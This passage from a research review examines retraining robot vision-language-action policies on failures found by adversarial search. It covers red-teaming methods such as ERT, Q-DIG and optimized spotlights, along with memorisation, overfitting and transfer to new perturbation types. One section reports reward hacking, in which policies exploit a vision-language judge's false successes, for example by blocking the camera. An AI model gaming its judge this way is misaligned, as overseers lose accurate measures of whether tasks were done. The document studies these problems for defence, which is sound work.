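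| Discarding the input that the search perturbs | It no longer uses colour | A task that no policy can do without colour |
| Moving failures elsewhere | It copes with the lamp but fails more often when the camera shifts | Success before and after retraining under perturbation types the search did not vary |
| Exploiting the simulator or the judge | It pins the cup against the tray, and the judge counts this as a success | A second simulator, a physical robot or a person watching the videos |

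### Memorising the found scenarios

Retraining may use each of a few dozen failures hundreds of times, so the policy can memorize the movements for those scenes instead of learning to find the cup. Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, trained π0 by trial and error on three hand-made simulated scenes. It succeeded in 96.7% of attempts on those scenes but only 35% to 38% on other sets of scenes, though those sets may also have been harder. In a comparison that avoided this problem by testing on the same unseen scenes, training on 50 scenes gave a success rate 24.7 percentage points higher than training on one.

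VLAs can memorise their nominal data too. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that scores above 90% on LIBERO largely reflect fixed responses learned from the training set. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, tested this by moving the object the robot had to pick up. π0.5 succeeded in all 200 attempts with the object in its usual place, in about 60% with the object 14 cm away, and in about 10% or fewer at 28 cm.

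RageVLA's developers tested whether their policy used object positions or just repeated memorised movements. RageVLA receives a list of the objects in the scene and their positions, along with the camera images. The developers gave each object on the list another object's position but left the images unchanged. In the original layouts, where a memorised movement would still have worked, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy was using the listed positions. Most VLAs don't receive such a list, but engineers can test any policy by moving the actual objects.

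Held-out failures expose memorisation only if they differ enough from the training failures. If the search returns fifty failures that differ only in their shade of blue and the engineers reserve ten at random, nearly every reserved shade will have a close neighbour in the training data. Reserving a whole group, such as every failure with the cup on the left, is a harder test. Goel and colleagues held out no shapes in their plug experiments.

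### Robust overfitting in image models

In image classifiers, this kind of overfitting can worsen as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained classifiers on a fixed set of images, which an attack altered throughout training to mislead the current model. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2% partway through training and then rose to 51.4%, while the error rate on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger set, the error rate on attacked test images rose from 62.7% to 85.5% when they continued training an existing model.

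Their remedy was early stopping. They held out 1,000 training images, attacked them throughout training and kept the version of the model that did best on them. For a smaller network, this gave a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best version in hindsight. Several standard remedies for overfitting did no better on their own. Early stopping also made the basic training method as good as TRADES, a newer method that had seemed much better. Part of the field's apparent progress therefore came from differences in when people stopped training.

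*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that this problem is more severe when the attack can make larger changes. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) also reports it in a method that trains against shifts in the whole data distribution.

More varied training data improves robustness. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added images generated by a diffusion model to the training data and reached 70.69% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, 4.58 percentage points above the previous best (*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*). *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains from using a diffusion model's internal features as an extra training signal.

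These results are all for classifiers, and robot policies may behave differently. But testing the policy on held-out failures during retraining takes little extra work in simulation and would show whether the same thing is happening. If engineers use those failures to decide when to stop retraining, they need a second held-out set for the final measurement, because choosing the version that does best on one set makes its score on that set slightly too high.

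### Discarding the input that the search perturbs

Divide the policy's observation into colour, $c$, and everything else, $z$. If the correct action in every training task depends only on $z$, then the best policy satisfies

$$\pi^*(a \mid z, c) = \pi^*(a \mid z),$$

so a policy that ignores colour can fit the data as well as any other. Training under random coloured lights makes ignoring colour more attractive still, because a policy that relies on colour will make more errors. Held-out failures under the lamp won't expose the loss, and neither will a renewed search over lamp settings. The policy really has become robust to the lamp, but it will fail when someone asks for the red cup and there is a blue one beside it.

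Policies can ignore instructions for the same reason. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) attributes this to the very low conditional entropy $H(\ell \mid v)$ in LIBERO, the uncertainty about the instruction $\ell$ that remains once the scene $v is known. If each scene always comes with the same instruction, this entropy is zero and the policy can identify the task without using the instruction.

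In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that a policy can look robust to reworded instructions when it largely ignores them. Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate only from 97.1% to 81.5%. When they left the instruction blank, success hardly changed on a set of tasks that involve picking up different objects, though it fell substantially on the longest tasks. When they changed the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success dropped to almost zero, and the policy still tended to go for the original object.

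A blank or contradictory input is therefore a useful test, but the result needs interpretation. Fei and colleagues also blacked out the main camera but left the robot's wrist camera working, and three VLAs still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of attempts. These models were making sensible use of a second camera, which helps explain why they cope with changes in lighting.

Engineers should also check that the perturbation reaches the policy. Singh and Kanjilal found that LIBERO-PRO's software takes the instruction from the task file's name, which stays the same when the benchmark rewords the instruction. The usual test program therefore gives the policy the original wording even in the "reworded" test. A search that varied instructions this way would find no weakness in how any policy handles language.

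Researchers had already seen image models become too insensitive. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes got worse at detecting changes that alter the correct answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes such changes to handwritten digits, including one that turns a 3 into a 5. The more robust a model was to ordinary attacks, the more often its labels for the altered digits differed from those people gave.

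### The spotlight study

Watanabe and colleagues provide the clearest robot example. To defend against the spotlights found by their search method, FLARE, they trained SmolVLA on images with broad random changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. Hue could shift by up to 180 degrees in either direction, which covers the full range of hues.

The table gives success rates in simulation for the original and augmented models on three sets of LIBERO tasks.

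| Test | Spatial, original | Spatial, augmented | Object, original | Object, augmented | LIBERO-10, original | LIBERO-10, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 81.2% | 79.4% | 89.4% | 89.8% | 58.4% | 50.2% |
| Random spotlights | 15.4% | 77.4% | 7.8% | 91.6% | 22.4% | 49.2% |
| Optimized spotlight | 0.0% | 78.8% | 0.0% | 93.2% | 0.0% | 47.2% |
| Greyscale images | 0.0% | 80.1% | 10.0% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 47.8% |

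The repair looks almost complete from the spotlight results alone. The greyscale results show that the augmented model no longer needed colour for these tasks, but they don't prove that it would ignore colour when colour mattered. The augmentation could reduce saturation to zero, so the model had already trained on grey or nearly grey images.

In one task, a physical robot arm had to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, depending on the instruction. Each policy made 80 attempts in normal light and 80 under a spotlight. The number of times each policy picked the wrong ball can be calculated from the published failure rates.

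| Policy and training | Success, normal light | Success, spotlight | Wrong ball in normal light |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, original | 78.8% | 21.3% | 2 of 80 |
| SmolVLA, broad augmentation | 48.8% | 37.5% | 37 of 80 |
| SmolVLA, hue unchanged | 95.0% | 88.8% | 0 of 80 |
| π0.5, original | 47.5% | 18.8% | 35 of 80 |
| π0.5, broad augmentation | 40.0% | 47.5% | 38 of 80 |
| π0.5, hue unchanged | 51.3% | 55.0% | 39 of 80 |

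With broad augmentation, SmolVLA succeeded 39 times in normal light and took the wrong ball 37 times, so it chose between the balls no better than chance. This happened because a hue shift during training can turn the red ball blue while the instruction still asks for red, so colour no longer reliably indicates which ball the robot should pick up.

Their remedy, ChromaGuard, leaves hue alone but keeps the other random changes. With it, SmolVLA did better than the original in both kinds of light, and also when choosing between red and pink, which have similar hues. In normal light, it succeeded in 82.5% of 40 attempts, compared with 65.0% for the original and 50.0% with broad augmentation. When Watanabe and colleagues narrowed the changes to saturation and brightness, success under the spotlight fell from 88.8% to 45.0% on the red-and-blue task, but the policy still never took the wrong ball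 in normal light. These results suggest that leaving hue alone preserves the policy's use of colour, and that the wide range of the other changes provides much of the robustness. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) proposed a similar remedy for image models, replacing arbitrary colour changes with ones based on the physics of light.

The remedy helped π0.5 much less. In normal light, success rose by 3.8 percentage points, or three attempts out of 80, and all 39 failures involved the wrong ball. The original π0.5 already chose balls at close to chance, and Watanabe and colleagues suspect that its pretraining is the cause. Leaving hue unchanged can't preserve an ability that the policy never had. The larger gain under the spotlight probably came from better grasping, since most of the remaining failures there also involved the wrong ball.

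Watanabe and colleagues call their defence adversarial training, but unlike the retraining loop, it does not train the policy on the spotlights found by the search. They state a minimax objective, then approximate the worst case by sampling uniformly from broad ranges. The study therefore shows that random variation can make a policy discard an input, but not that training on the found spotlights would do the same.

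They also don't say whether they optimized the spotlight again for the augmented model. A new search should find a spotlight that does more harm than the average random one, but random spotlights did slightly more harm than the optimized one on two of the three sets of tasks. This suggests that they reused the old settings. The differences are small, though, and even a new search would find little that hurt the policy if lighting no longer affected it. They list adaptive attacks as unexplored. The 78.8% on LIBERO-Spatial is therefore best read as success on a held-out failure of the original policy.

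*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tests its detector against attacks designed with full knowledge of it. The attacks that still misled the robot were detectable, and as they were made harder to detect, they eventually became no more harmful than a patch of random noise.

### Moving failures to places the search does not look

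A policy that can no longer rely on one cue may rely more heavily on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) discusses this "Whac-a-Mole" effect in classifiers. For example, a classifier trained to ignore the background of a photograph may depend more on a watermark. A cup policy that stops using colour may likewise depend more on where the cup usually stands. A search that varies only the lamp will then return fewer failures, even though the robot fails more often when the cup is in a new place.

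To detect this, engineers have to test both the original and the retrained policy on changes that the search didn't make. If success on these stays the same, the repair is narrow but has done no harm. Guo and colleagues found this pattern with BYOVLA, a method that edits distracting regions out of the camera images. On average, it raised π0's success by 4.0 percentage points under visual perturbations and by 0.0 under the other kinds. If success falls, the repair has fixed some failures but introduced others. This happened when Guo and colleagues trained π0 on random input perturbations, which improved its success under camera perturbations but reduced it under external force.

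RageVLA's results are similarly uneven. Its training data varied the objects' positions, the surroundings and the wording, but not the objects' appearance. On LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects or changed tasks, its smaller version averaged 55% and π0.5 averaged 11%. When the objects looked different in the long tasks, RageVLA succeeded in 45% of attempts and π0.5 in 92%. The ranking of two policies can therefore depend heavily on what the test varies, but the comparison doesn't show that training moved the failures, because these are different models.

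### Exploiting the simulator or the judge

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, using only a vision-language model's verdicts as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often classified an attempt as successful too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut. Comparing the model's verdicts with the simulator's record of success exposed the problem.

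They reduced such errors by having a second model rewrite the judge's instructions. It tried up to 100 revisions on a few demonstrations, cutting each recording off at every point to create examples of unfinished tasks. It scored each revision by

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR},$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished attempts that the judge rejects and TPR is the share of completed ones that it accepts. The small weight on TPR makes false successes far more costly than missed ones. It also means that a judge that rejects everything scores 1.00, almost as much as a perfect judge at 1.01, so they ran the process several times and kept the best result. The unfinished examples still come from demonstrations that were going well. They wouldn't include a cup pinned against the tray, so engineers should also test the judge on attempts by the retrained policy.

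*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on language models, concludes that a policy can exploit a judge's consistent false positives only if it can reach whatever triggers them. In one case it covers, the model found answers, mostly empty ones, that the judge wrongly accepted, and training collapsed in five of ten runs. A robot might similarly learn to block the camera's view of the cup. Imitating successful attempts doesn't avoid the problem. If engineers keep the shortest successful run from each scenario, as Zhao and colleagues do, and the judge sometimes reports success too early, they will tend to keep the runs it misjudged.

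The simulator can be wrong as well. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) compares π0's success on 11 real tasks, such as closing a microwave, with its success in four simulated versions of them. π0 succeeded in 67.3% of attempts on the real robot, but in simulation it succeeded in between 0% and 32.7%, depending on how the developers had set the physics. It grasped a box in every real attempt and in none of the simulated ones. Each task had only five attempts, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. A search in such a simulator would return many failures that a real robot doesn't have, and retraining could fix them without making the real robot any better.

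Testing a policy in a second simulator helps if that simulator doesn't have the same flaw as the first. *PrimeSim* (2026) describes training policies in a learned simulator, with a learned classifier judging success, and then testing them in a separate simulator.

### When a patch is enough

A repair that works only for the failure it targeted can still be useful. In another of Watanabe and colleagues' tests, the robot had to put a red ball in a black bin, with no other ball present. Broad augmentation raised SmolVLA's success rate from zero to 67.5% under the spotlight and from 67.5% to 77.5% in normal light. The policy had stopped using colour, but that wouldn't matter if this were the robot's only job.

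If a patch lowers success in some conditions, as it did with the deformed plug, its overall value depends on how often each condition comes up. For the red and blue balls, broad augmentation raised success by 16.2 points under the spotlight and lowered it by 30.0 points in normal light. It would therefore raise overall success only if the robot made more than about 65% of its attempts under the spotlight.

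A patch makes the most sense when a few known conditions cause most of the failures. If one lamp in a factory causes 60% of them, fixing the policy's weakness under that lamp prevents most failures, even if the policy does no better under any other lamp. Repairing conditions one at a time is slow when a hundred of them each cause 1% of the failures, so the robot then needs improvements that carry over from one condition to others. Engineers also need to know what tasks the robot will be given. A policy that has stopped using colour is fine for one red ball but will have trouble when the factory adds a blue one, because it can't tell them apart by colour.

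A patch is much less useful against someone trying to make the robot fail, since they can switch to a different light. For a fixed workstation, replacing the lamp may be easier than retraining the policy.

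## Whether the gains carry over to other perturbations and other searches

Retraining the cup policy on failures under blue light may help it only under that light, or it may also help under other lamps, with a moved camera, or on failures that a different search would find. The table orders these cases by how far each test is from the training data.

| Distance | What differs from the training data | Test for a cup policy retrained under blue light |
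|---|---|---|
| New instances | Only the individual scenarios | Blue-lit scenes kept out of retraining |
| New setting | The value of a factor that training varied | Green light |
| New type | The factor itself | A shifted camera |
| Another search | The procedure that chose the scenarios | Failures that a different optimizer or objective finds |

Transfer to another search comes last because the new search can differ from the original in every respect, though it doesn't have to. Zhao and colleagues' results for π0.5 show that changing the search can matter even when both searches vary the same properties.

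### From blue light to other colours

The best evidence for transfer to a new setting comes from RoboART, the image-editing system that Majumdar and colleagues presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2025. It makes its predictions in four steps:

1. An image-editing model applies a written change, such as blue light, to 100 camera images from the start of ordinary attempts. It makes four versions of each, and a vision-language model keeps the best one or rejects them all.
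2. The policy processes each edited image, and the system measures how far the policy's internal representation is from those of the most similar ordinary images.
3. The system counts an image as anomalous if this distance exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold so that the share of anomalous ordinary images matches the policy's ordinary failure rate, which was about 35%.
4. The predicted success rate is 1 minus the share of edited images that are anomalous. If 80 of 100 blue-lit images are anomalous, the prediction is 20%.

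The method assumes that a policy fails about as often as its observations look unfamiliar to it. Majumdar and colleagues checked this for two policies under twelve changes: three colours of light, three colours of table background, four distracting objects, a person near the table and a different table height. The predictions were off by 10 percentage points on average for one policy and 19 for the other. The method correctly identified a surprising weakness to table height. Changing the height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference. The method can't predict the effect of changes that don't show in an image, such as a heavier object.

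They retrained the first policy with about 300 demonstrations from the three conditions predicted to be worst for it: blue light, a blue background and the changed table height. Success rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and two- to fivefold under red and green light and on red and green backgrounds.

This is near transfer, although Majumdar and colleagues call it cross-domain generalization. Red light is a new setting of a factor that training had already varied. The new data also varied the colour of both the lamp and the table, so a policy that learned to rely less on colour would improve in all six colour conditions. A test of transfer to a new type of perturbation would have used the distracting objects or the person near the table. Majumdar and colleagues had tested the original policy with these, but they tested the retrained policy only in ordinary conditions, at the new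 table height, and with coloured lights and backgrounds.

Success in ordinary conditions rose too, so part of the gain may come from generally better grasping. Retraining a second copy of the policy on 300 more ordinary demonstrations would have measured that part. Reporting the gains as ratios makes them look larger where the initial success rate was low, since a rise from 10% to 50% is fivefold but a rise from 50% to 100% is only twofold.

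### Perturbation types left out of training

Fei and colleagues built LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that allows a comparison between trained and untrained perturbation types. Its 10,030 test scenarios alter LIBERO tasks in seven ways. To make training data, they replayed LIBERO's recorded actions in altered scenes and kept the attempts that still succeeded, yielding more than 20,000 recordings. They then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on these for 100,000 steps.

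Replaying recorded movements works only if they still complete the task. They do with a different lamp, but they miss the target object if it has moved. The training data therefore included scenes with extra objects but none in which the target object had moved. It also left out changes to the arm's starting position.

| Perturbation type | In training? | Success before | Success after | Share of failures removed |
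|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | Yes | 55.6% | 92.8% | 84% |
| Image noise | Yes | 78.6% | 89.3% | 50% |
| Background | Yes | 91.0% | 93.9% | 32% |
| Lighting | Yes | 92.7% | 94.9% | 30% |
| Object layout | Partly | 68.7% | 77.6% | 28% |
| Instructions | Yes | 81.0% | 85.8% | 25% |
| Arm's starting position | No | 21.7% | 30.3% | 11% |

The last column, calculated from the other figures, accounts for some types having little room for improvement. Performance under changes to the arm's starting position had the most room to improve, but retraining removed the smallest share of those failures. The gain is still real, because it was measured over 1,550 tests and appeared in all four sets of tasks. It may come partly from the extra training steps, since no copy was trained equally long on unaltered data. Even after retraining, the policy did worse on this type than UniVLA, another VLA,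 which succeeded 46.2% of the time without any such training.

Fei and colleagues describe the overall rise, from 67.9% to 79.5%, as better robustness to unseen variations. Most of these variations were new instances of types already used in training. For example, the camera angles in the tests differed from those in training by 5 degrees. Camera tests account for about half of the gain.

Other VLA results fit this pattern. RobustVLA gained only 3.7 points under external forces, the one type of perturbation missing from its training. STRONG-VLA gained 11 points on new types of text perturbation and zero on new types of image perturbation.

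*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 on a real robot that had to put one of six objects into one of three containers. It looked at two kinds of failure that can have separate causes. In one, the robot reaches for a distracting object near its wrist camera. In the other, the gripper closes on nothing and the robot lifts its arm anyway, because in successful demonstrations a lift always follows a grasp.

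They prepared three additions to the training data, none of which came from an adversarial search. The first used image editing to put distracting objects into the wrist-camera images without changing the correct action. The second replaced brief instructions with detailed descriptions in some examples. The third paired recordings of random movements and failed grasps with new instructions that described what the robot had actually done.

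| Training data | Task success | Reached for the distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 demonstrations | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| 500, with edited distractors | 52% | 36% | 80% |
| 500, with detailed descriptions | 54% | 62% | 78% |
| 500, with random and failed movements | 56% | 64% | 44% |
| 500, with all three | 84% | 20% | 24% |

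Each count is out of 50 trials. Edited distractors reduced wrong reaches from 34 to 18 but empty lifts only from 41 to 40. Recordings of random and failed movements led to 19 fewer empty lifts but only two fewer wrong reaches. Each addition reduced the failure it targeted and had almost no effect on the other. Combining the additions may produce some transfer, since adding edited distractors to the other two reduced empty lifts from 19 to 12, but a difference of that size could be chance.

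Liu and colleagues also checked whether the policy had merely stopped using its wrist camera. A policy without that camera reached for the distractor in only 12% of trials, but it selected the correct object in only 48%. The policy trained with all three additions reached for the distractor in 20% and selected the correct object in 90%. They propose a score that captures both requirements:

$$\frac{2S(1-R)}{S + (1-R)}.$$

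Here $R$ measures how much the policy's action changes after an edit that should not affect it, and $S$ is the share of the required change that the policy makes after an edit that calls for a different action. If $R = 0.2$ and $S = 0.5$, the score is 0.62. A policy that ignores the input has $R = 0$ but also $S = 0$, so it scores zero. Across 36 trained policies, the score's rank correlation with success at avoiding such failures was 0.72, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success.

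"Retraining Robot Policies on Failures Found by Adversarial Search" also trains π0.5 on uncluttered scenes from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark, and tests it in scenes with random clutter, textures, lighting, table heights and instruction wording. Success was 58.2% with all three additions, compared with a published figure of 46.0% for π0.5 alone. Without the edited distractors it was 49.8%, so most of the gain depended on them. Training on images with edited distractors is close to training for clutter, so without separate results for clutter, lighting and table height, it is unclear how much of the gain carried over to new types of perturbation.

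### Conflicts between perturbation types

Training on one type of perturbation can also make a model less robust to another. Researchers studied this problem in image classifiers years before VLAs existed. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that even in a very simple task, robustness to some types conflicts with robustness to others.

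Suppose a classifier has to sort images into a positive and a negative class. One strong feature has the value +1 or −1 and usually matches the class. There are also 10,000 noisy weak features, which average +0.03 in positive images and −0.03 in negative ones. Each weak feature is nearly useless by itself, but their sum averages +300 or −300 and is quite reliable.

One attack can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is enough to make the weak features of a positive image look negative but hardly affects the strong feature. The other can make changes that add up to 2, which is enough to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but barely affects a sum of 300.

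An image with a positive strong feature and negative weak features could be a positive image after the first attack or a negative image after the second. Whichever label the classifier assigns will be wrong in one of these cases, so its error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least 50%.

Tramèr and Boneh found a milder conflict in real classifiers, which they tested on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Training against small changes to every pixel gave 71.0% accuracy under that attack but only about 19% under larger changes to a few pixels. Robustness carried over much better from the larger changes to the small ones, since training against the larger changes gave 66.2% accuracy under that attack and 53.4% under the small ones. Training on rotated and shifted images left accuracy under small pixel changes at zero.

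Training on both pixel attacks gave 61.1% accuracy against an attacker who picks the worse one for each image, about five points below the 66.2% it could have reached if the two had not conflicted. Training on several types therefore worked much better than relying on transfer.

Combined perturbations are harder still. A classifier trained on both rotations and small pixel changes had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker chose one of them and 56.0% when the attacker could mix weaker versions of the two. Fei and colleagues found something similar for OpenVLA-OFT before their retraining. It succeeded 85.8% of the time with a changed background, 57.3% with a moved camera, and 37.7% with both. If the two effects were independent, success with both would be about 49%. For all 15 pairs they tested, the combined success rate was lower than the product of the two separate rates.

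These results don't mean that a robot's perturbation types will conflict. Tramèr and Boneh's attacks pick the most harmful change for every image, which is much more severe than a new lamp or background. Success rose on all seven types after Fei and colleagues' retraining. But success on an untrained type could still have fallen.

### Instructions from rival searches

The most direct comparison of different searches concerns the wording of instructions. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) introduced a search called ERT in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, receives a picture of the scene and a short name for the task, then writes five sets of instructions, and ERT keeps the most varied set. The robot tries each instruction in that set, and the ones it fails to carry out go into the next prompt as examples.

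Karnik and colleagues compared ERT's instructions with plain rephrasing, in which GPT-4o rewords the existing instructions without seeing a picture or any results from the robot. This makes rephrasing a useful control for whether a search is necessary. The policy 3D Diffuser Actor succeeded about 90% of the time with one benchmark's original instructions, 66.9% with rephrased ones and 53% with ERT's.

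Instructions that ERT refined only against 3D Diffuser Actor also reduced the success of GR-1, another policy. The two policies evidently share some weaknesses, but this doesn't show that a repair would carry over. Karnik and colleagues suggest adding the failing instructions to the training data but haven't tested this.

Some of these instructions don't belong in training. One failure, "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully", is listed in the paper's table under the task of pushing something into a drawer. If the table is right, the instruction describes the wrong task, and training on it would teach the policy a false meaning.

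Srikanth and colleagues' own search, Q-DIG, stores at most one instruction for each of the eight styles. In each round, it picks a stored instruction and prompts GPT-4o to rewrite it in a chosen style, using a picture of the scene. The VLA attempts the task with the new instructions, and a language model classifies each one by style. A new instruction replaces the stored one in its style if its boundary score is higher.

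Q-DIG and ERT aren't very independent. Both use GPT-4o and the same pictures, and five of Q-DIG's eight styles come from Karnik and colleagues' analysis of ERT's failures. The main difference is that Q-DIG sets out to cover all the styles. On LIBERO, its instructions covered 97% of them, compared with 33% for ERT's and 36% for rephrasing. The 40 people surveyed also ranked Q-DIG's instructions as the most natural.

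For retraining, Srikanth and colleagues used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks that all start from the same scene, so the policy needs the instruction to identify the task. Each method generated ten instructions per task, of which they used eight for training and held out two. They divided the 50 existing demonstrations of each task among the eight new instructions and the original. The table gives success rates on the original instructions and the held-out ones.

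| VLA | Added instructions | Original | Rephrased | ERT | Q-DIG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 97.4% | 90.3% | 66.2% | 63.9% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Rephrased | 62.2% | 63.4% | 53.3% | 47.6% | 55.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | ERT | 94.6% | 90.8% | 91.1% | 76.4% | 87.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Q-DIG | 93.8% | 84.7% | 66.9% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| π0.5 | None | 96.8% | 90.7% | 62.3% | 67.5% | 76.8% |
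| π0.5 | Rephrased | 96.8% | 96.0% | 72.7% | 71.9% | 82.6% |
| π0.5 | ERT | 96.4% | 95.9% | 69.6% | 74.8% | 82.4% |
| π0.5 | Q-DIG | 96.4% | 95.7% | 70.8% | 73.4% | 82.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | None | 77.0% | 28.2% | 18.1% | 33.7% | 33.9% |
| GR00T N1.6 | Rephrased | 51.6% | 44.4% | 36.1% | 42.4% | 42.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | ERT | 46.6% | 30.1% | 41.9% | 33.6% | 36.8% |
| GR00T N1.6 | Q-DIG | 64.8% | 47.7% | 37.6% | 55.1% | 49.4% |

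Training on Q-DIG's instructions raised OpenVLA-OFT's success on unseen Q-DIG instructions by 25.0 points. When Srikanth and colleagues repeated this with five different splits of the ten instructions, success averaged 87.1%, so a lucky choice of held-out instructions doesn't explain the gain. But success on ERT's instructions rose by only 0.7 points. How much more robust to wording the policy appears therefore depends on which method generated the test instructions.

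With OpenVLA-OFT, the gains from ERT training carried over better than those from Q-DIG training. ERT training raised success by 24.9 points on ERT's own unseen instructions and by 12.5 on Q-DIG's. With GR00T N1.6, the gains from Q-DIG training carried over better. It added 19.5 points on ERT's instructions, while ERT training added nothing on Q-DIG's. Neither search is therefore reliably better at producing gains that carry over, and a result for one VLA may not hold for another.

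For π0.5, the choice of added instructions hardly mattered. All three versions averaged between 82.3% and 82.6%, and rephrasing gave the highest success on ERT's instructions. The benefit seems to come from having several wordings per task, and the search added nothing beyond what rephrasing provided.

### The effect on the original instructions

Retraining sometimes sharply reduced success on the original instructions, which is the nominal performance in this experiment. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.4% to 62.2% when retrained with rephrased instructions, and GR00T N1.6 lost 12 to 30 points with each of the three methods. GR00T N1.6's average across all instructions still rose because each instruction counts equally and six of the seven per task were new. If most users gave the original instruction, all three retrained versions of GR00T N1.6 would be worse than the one they replaced.

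One possible cause is the training mixture, in which only about a ninth of the demonstrations had the original instruction and the rest had new wording. OpenVLA-OFT lost little with the same mixture when the wording came from ERT or Q-DIG, and π0.5 lost almost nothing in any version, so the effect depends on the VLA. Keeping the original instruction for more of the demonstrations would be simple to try.

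The mixture can't explain why rephrasing hurt OpenVLA-OFT so much. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that rephrased instructions, written without a picture, made the policy overfit to irrelevant quirks of language. But rephrasing didn't hurt π0.5, and it lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success even on other rephrased instructions, from 90.3% to 63.4%, which looks more like a training run that went wrong. Repeating the run would help settle this.

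Rephrasing also did best when Srikanth and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on five tasks in another simulator, SimplerEnv. Success on unseen instructions rose from 37.0% to 60.5% with rephrasing, 54.3% with ERT and 52.2% with Q-DIG. They point out that Q-DIG comes first, with 63.6%, if they exclude opening the top drawer, a task where the original VLA struggled. But if every task counts equally, the Q-DIG version must have succeeded about 7% of the time on that task and the rephrasing version about 57%, so the exclusion leaves out a large weakness of Q-DIG.

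Two Q-DIG instructions for pushing a can were kept out of training and tested on a real arm. Success rose from 0 to 7 in ten attempts with one and from 8 to 9 with the other. ERT's instructions were not tested on the arm.

### The distances tested so far

| Distance | Training and test | Result before and after | Trials per figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instances | Q-DIG instructions, OpenVLA-OFT in simulation | 63.9% to 88.9% | 1,000, with 20 instructions |
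| New instances | Q-DIG instructions, real arm | 40% to 80% | 20, with 2 instructions |
| New instances | LIBERO-Plus, camera position | 55.6% to 92.8% | 1,599 |
| New setting | RoboART, blue to red and green | Two- to fivefold rise | About 20 per condition for the original policy |
| New type | LIBERO-Plus, arm's starting position | 21.7% to 30.3% | 1,550 |
| New type | PerturBot, edited distractors tested on empty grasps | 82% to 80% failures | 50 |
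| Another search | Q-DIG training, ERT instructions, three VLAs | Gains of 0.7, 8.5 and 19.5 points | 1,000, with 20 instructions |
| Another search | ERT training, Q-DIG instructions, three VLAs | Gains of 12.5, 7.3 and −0.1 points | 1,000, with 20 instructions |

It is well established that the gains carry over to new instances of a perturbation. These gains are large in simulation, and results on real robots give some support. There is also good evidence that the gains carry over to a new setting, but only for colour and on one robot. On new types of perturbation, the gains are small or absent. On instructions from another search, they range from none to almost as large as on those from the original search.

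PerturBot's tests could have missed a modest transfer between perturbation types, because with 50 trials per policy, two success rates near 50% can differ by almost 20 points by chance. Detecting a rise as small as the one for the arm's starting position would take about 400 trials per policy, which is easy in simulation but slow on a real robot.

Each figure from the instruction tests is based on many attempts but only 20 different instructions. Success can vary greatly with the wording, so 50 more attempts with the same instruction add much less information than a new instruction would. Both searches also varied only the wording, and they looked for failures of the original VLAs, not the retrained ones. None of these studies tests a retrained policy using both a different search and different types of perturbation.

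## Attacking the retrained policy with a new search

Held-out failures can't reveal weaknesses that retraining introduced. Suppose the search can set 10,000 combinations of lamp colour and cup position, and the cup policy fails in 100 of them. Retraining repairs 95 of the 100 but causes failures in 60 combinations that used to work. The repair rate on held-out failures would be about 95%, although the number of failing combinations has dropped only from 100 to 65.

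Finding the 60 new failures takes a new search against the retrained policy. In research on attacks against machine-learning models, an attack designed for the defended model is called an adaptive attack.

### Repairing a Go program

The clearest experiment comes from the board game Go. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of repairing KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. Earlier researchers had trained an adversary that loses to amateurs but beat KataGo in 97% of games. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A human can easily prevent this by capturing the small group first, but KataGo misjudges such positions.

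KataGo chooses each move with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Each visit in this search extends one line of play. More visits make KataGo stronger, and 64 per move are enough for superhuman play. The adversaries learn by playing many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. They can query its network but can't access its parameters. In the retraining loop, training an adversary is the search for failures, and each game that KataGo loses is a failure.

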